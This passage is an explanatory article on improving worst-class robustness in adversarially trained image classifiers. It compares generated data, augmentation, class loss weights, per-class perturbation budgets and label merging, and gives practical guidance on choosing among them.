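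The first network trained on generated images was 10.6 points more robust on its worst class than the TRADES network, even though its training treated all classes the same. Its average was also 8.5 points higher, so the gap between average and worst class narrowed by only about 2 points. Adding the penalty narrowed the gap by another 4.5 points for this network and by 4.8 for the larger WRN-70-16. Extra data and class-specific training therefore seem to complement each other.

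Transforming existing images did less for the worst class. Medi and colleagues combined TRIX with three common kinds of augmentation, which alter or blend training images. Average robust accuracy rose by one to two points, but worst-class robust accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

### Choosing a remedy

For TRADES, class weights on the clean-image loss term are the best first step. They add little computation, account for most of DAFA's gain on the smaller networks, and can improve clean accuracy on the worst class. Separate budgets are worth trying next, with larger budgets for vulnerable classes than for similar classes that are more resistant. The likely gain from separate budgets is two to four points on CIFAR-10, which takes several training runs to confirm.

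For standard adversarial training, the engineer should also start with DAFA's loss weights, but leave out the larger budgets. Smaller budgets for vulnerable classes, as in CFA, are a better candidate. No published test shows how much they would add to DAFA's loss weights, so the engineer should test the weights with and without them.

If a robust network already exists, training it for two epochs with FAAL or the confusion penalty takes far less compute than retraining it with new budgets. An engineer who needs higher clean accuracy should try lowering the robustness weight in TRADES before changing settings for individual classes.

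More data is the better remedy when a class does well on attacked training images but poorly on held-out ones, because a higher loss weight would only make the network fit the same training images more closely. If the class does poorly on both, the network has not learned its training images, and loss weights, budgets or a larger network are more promising. More data is also worth trying when every class is weak, because there is little robustness to shift between classes by changing weights or budgets.

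Sometimes it is better to change the labels than the perturbation budgets. Under attack, the TRADES network that Tian and colleagues examined classified 262 of 1,000 cat images correctly and labeled 254 as dogs. If an application treats cats and dogs alike, merging the two classes would make all 516 of those answers correct, though an attacker who knew about the merger would aim for other classes and cause some of those images to be misclassified.
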